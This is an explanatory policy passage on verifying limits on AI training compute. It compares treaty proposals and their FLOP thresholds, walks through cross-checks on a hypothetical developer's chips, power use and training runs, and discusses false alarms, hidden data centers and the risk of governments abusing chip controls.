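A filter uses a cheap measure to choose which cases get an expensive test. Suppose a country's developers carry out 500 large training runs a year, ten of which produce a dangerous model, and a thorough test costs $2 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, while testing only 40 models selected by a compute threshold would cost $80 million. If those 40 include eight of the dangerous models, and the test detects 90 percent of the dangerous models it examines, it will find about seven of the ten. A better test can't find the two that the threshold missed.

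A law can combine targets by making access to one depend on duties about another. For example, a government might let a company buy advanced chips only after the company shows that it complies with rules on security and testing. The Moratorium Act would apply a condition to a whole industry, since nobody could build until Congress had passed other laws. A condition on each company is fairer, because the company can meet it by its own efforts.

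Regulators can cross-check records that different parties keep about the same activity, such as a cloud provider's bill and a developer's report of a training run. To fool officials, both parties would have to falsify their records in matching ways. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, adapts the accounting reports and inspections used for nuclear material to AI chips. Existing AI rules require much less verification. Ansari found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

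### Limits in the proposed treaties

Several proposed treaties use all three methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three would have inspectors rerun part of a developer's declared work to check the declaration.

Four of the eight set numerical limits. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American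 and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only approved techniques. The agreement would also cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, since many are already public. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored building.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would start with a training limit of 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would both allow 10^27. The last column of the table shows how long a secret site with 10,000 H100s, running at 35 percent of peak speed, would take to reach each limit.

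| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Supervision starts at (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Supervision starts at (FLOP/s) | Time for the secret site to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None | 33 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 | 9 years |
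| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 | 9 years |

A limit on computing speed can cover inference as well as training. *Keep the Future Human* would limit the rate of computation used to produce a model's outputs to 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Officials would have to count each copy of a model separately, or a popular chatbot would exceed the limit just by having many users.

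### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

The limits differ partly because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues chose a limit slightly below the computing power used for some leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They argue that nobody knows where the danger starts and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. At the prices given earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $300,000, so the ban would affect universities as well as frontier companies. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is more than three times the size of Alder's run. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, that limit won't restrict anyone until about 2027.

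The rest depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train now could be matched with 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years, because 3^6.3 is about 1,000. If progress were twice as fast, the same change would take about three years.

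*Taking control* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium above the same threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulation of a range below it. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, as estimated, 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit using broad tests of ability. If a new model trained with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP matched an older model trained with 10^25, the limit could fall to 4 × 10^24. They would not use the tests as the trigger, because a test can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

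Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Without that ban, about two chips could do in two years what 16 do now, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce, since early research can be small and private. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data used for training on monitored clusters. A developer that secretly found a better method would then risk exposing it by using it at scale.

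All of these limits depend on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will become impractical before tracking new chips or supervising known sites does. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Stricter limits therefore require officials to find smaller sites. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that neither *Keep the Future Human* nor the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, includes any method for finding hidden sites.

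### Chips for companies that join

One country could adopt a combined regime by itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let developers accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if they accepted government oversight. The duties build on Biden's executive order, which was still in force when Belfield wrote, and would become stricter over time:

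- Notice of a training run would become a risk assessment, and perhaps a request for approval.
- Companies that now describe their security would have to meet set standards.
- Reports on large data centers would expand to cover how companies use them, and inspectors would check that the reports match what they find.
- Independent testers would examine models, and regulators could refuse to allow a release.

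Belfield argues for making access to chips conditional on accepting oversight because companies can't usefully stockpile chips, which soon go out of date. A company that left the regime could keep its old chips but would fall behind. That would be a strong threat to Alder but a weak one to Birch, which never needed to be at the frontier. The condition would also have to cover rented chips, or a company could refuse oversight and use someone else's data center. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, since export controls don't cover domestic purchases.

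Belfield would extend the condition to countries through a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose safety rules met the standards of an international agency. A registry of the chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

### One developer, from purchase to release

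Suppose a country adopts such a regime for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Rowan, an invented developer, wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a data center that another company owns. It accepts the security rules and inspections, and the regulator allows it to buy 50,000 H100s. From then on, officials compare records at five points:

| Stage | Records that must agree | What a mismatch triggers |
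|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Nvidia's list of chips shipped and the data center's list of chips installed | A request for an explanation, then a count on site |
| Notice of the run | Rowan's planned FLOP and the chips and time it has reserved | No start until Rowan corrects or explains the plan |
| Training | The data center's usage records and Rowan's declared work | An explanation, then an inspection of the logs, then a pause for the chips in question |
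| Check of the run | Rowan's saved copies of the model and the inspectors' reruns | A pause in training and a wider investigation |
| Release | The model that testers examined and the model that Rowan sells | No release, or withdrawal until testers have examined the change |

At the purchase stage, suppose the data center lists only 48,800 of its 50,000 chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes asking owners to return chips at short notice. A request for 100 of the 50,000, chosen at random, would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,200 missing chips. Rowan might say the missing chips broke. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, and this country could do the same.

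In its notice, Rowan describes a model with 1 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the standard formula. Rowan has reserved 40,000 chips for 165 days, about as long as the training would take at 35 percent of the chips' peak speed. If Rowan had reserved them for 300 days, the regulator would ask what it planned to do with them for the other 135 days.

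After 90 days of training, the 50,000 chips have been available for 4.5 million chip-days. Rowan declares 3.6 million for the training run, 500,000 for serving customers and 200,000 for experiments. The remaining 200,000 chip-days could have done 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Birch used to train its model. Rowan says the chips were idle for that time.

Electrical measurements can test that claim. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the undeclared computation that a power reading could conceal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current in a single H200 and compared it with recordings of permitted work. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, but it could fail without warning if someone tampered with the recordings. Inspectors therefore need to control how they make the recordings. A result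 from one chip also may not hold for 50,000.

Inspectors can also rerun short pieces of the training between two saved copies of the model to see whether they get the same result. If 1 percent of Rowan's run differs from what it declared, checking 300 pieces at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one false piece. At release, officials can compare a code calculated from the model's weights with the code for the model they tested. Ordinary updates would also change the code, so the law would have to exempt small updates.

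The checks are stronger because Rowan doesn't own the data center. If Google were the developer, most of these records would come from Google itself, so officials would need outside records, such as TSMC's account of the chips it made and the utility's electricity readings.

### Costs and false alarms

Every extra target adds paperwork, inspectors and delay. If a developer needs approval from four agencies and each takes 30 days, getting the approvals one after another takes 120 days. A law could require the agencies to do their reviews at the same time and share one set of records.

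Belfield expects a high threshold to limit oversight to five to ten of the largest companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year. That wouldn't be true of a treaty that covers clusters of more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Many of the data centers in the larger group contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which ones do.

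Cross-checks also raise false alarms. If Rowan faces 20 comparisons a year and each has a 2 percent chance of an innocent mismatch, it has about a one in three chance of at least one mismatch. Shutting down a data center each time would be excessive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause and partial penalties.

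### The weakest route

Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. If officials caught 95 percent of false reports, 90 percent of undeclared work in known data centers and 20 percent of hidden data centers, a careful cheat would build a hidden data center, and better monitoring of the known ones wouldn't help.

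The remedy is to add independent checks on the weakly covered route. If three such checks each have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the chance that at least one finds it is 49 percent. Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of check, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs and intelligence work, and argue that each could eventually cover every route. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, while the hardware methods would take longer.

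Tracking every new chip would keep the number of untracked chips from growing, but it wouldn't find existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and they think around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. One percent of those would supply a 10,000-chip site. Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips as well, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

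### Power over computing

A government that decides who can have chips could reward its friends and punish its critics. The June 2026 action against Anthropic, which followed no published standard, already raised suspicions of this kind. Attaching conditions to chip access would give officials similar power over everything a company does.

Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and officials could still use these controls against a company they dislike.

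Laws and treaties can be designed to protect the companies they regulate. Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to operations that use thousands of chips, let inspectors test models without seeing their weights, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. A domestic law could also publish its conditions, set deadlines for decisions and let companies appeal to a court. The draft treaty has fewer protections. Its inspectors could refuse approval for a training run, and its governing council might be able to switch off chips remotely.

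### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer might need a couple of years.

They would deny chips to countries that don't join. They would also require the council to agree before one member sold chipmaking machines to another, because a country could build up its factories and then leave. Belfield thinks an agreement needs the active participation of only a few countries, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in production.

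This gives countries that import chips a strong reason to join, but China has much less reason because it makes some of its own. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, but that agency would have no inspectors in the country most able to compete with its members. Scher and colleagues propose that China and the United States lead jointly, though they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt.

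Ansari warns that developing and installing the hardware needed to verify a treaty may take about as long as chip production remains concentrated. If other countries learn to make advanced chips before that hardware is ready, the threat to withhold chips will lose much of its force. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export enforcement to test methods that a wider agreement could adopt later. For example, American officials could try short-notice requests for chips in Malaysia and learn whether sales records match the hardware without waiting for Beijing to sign an agreement.
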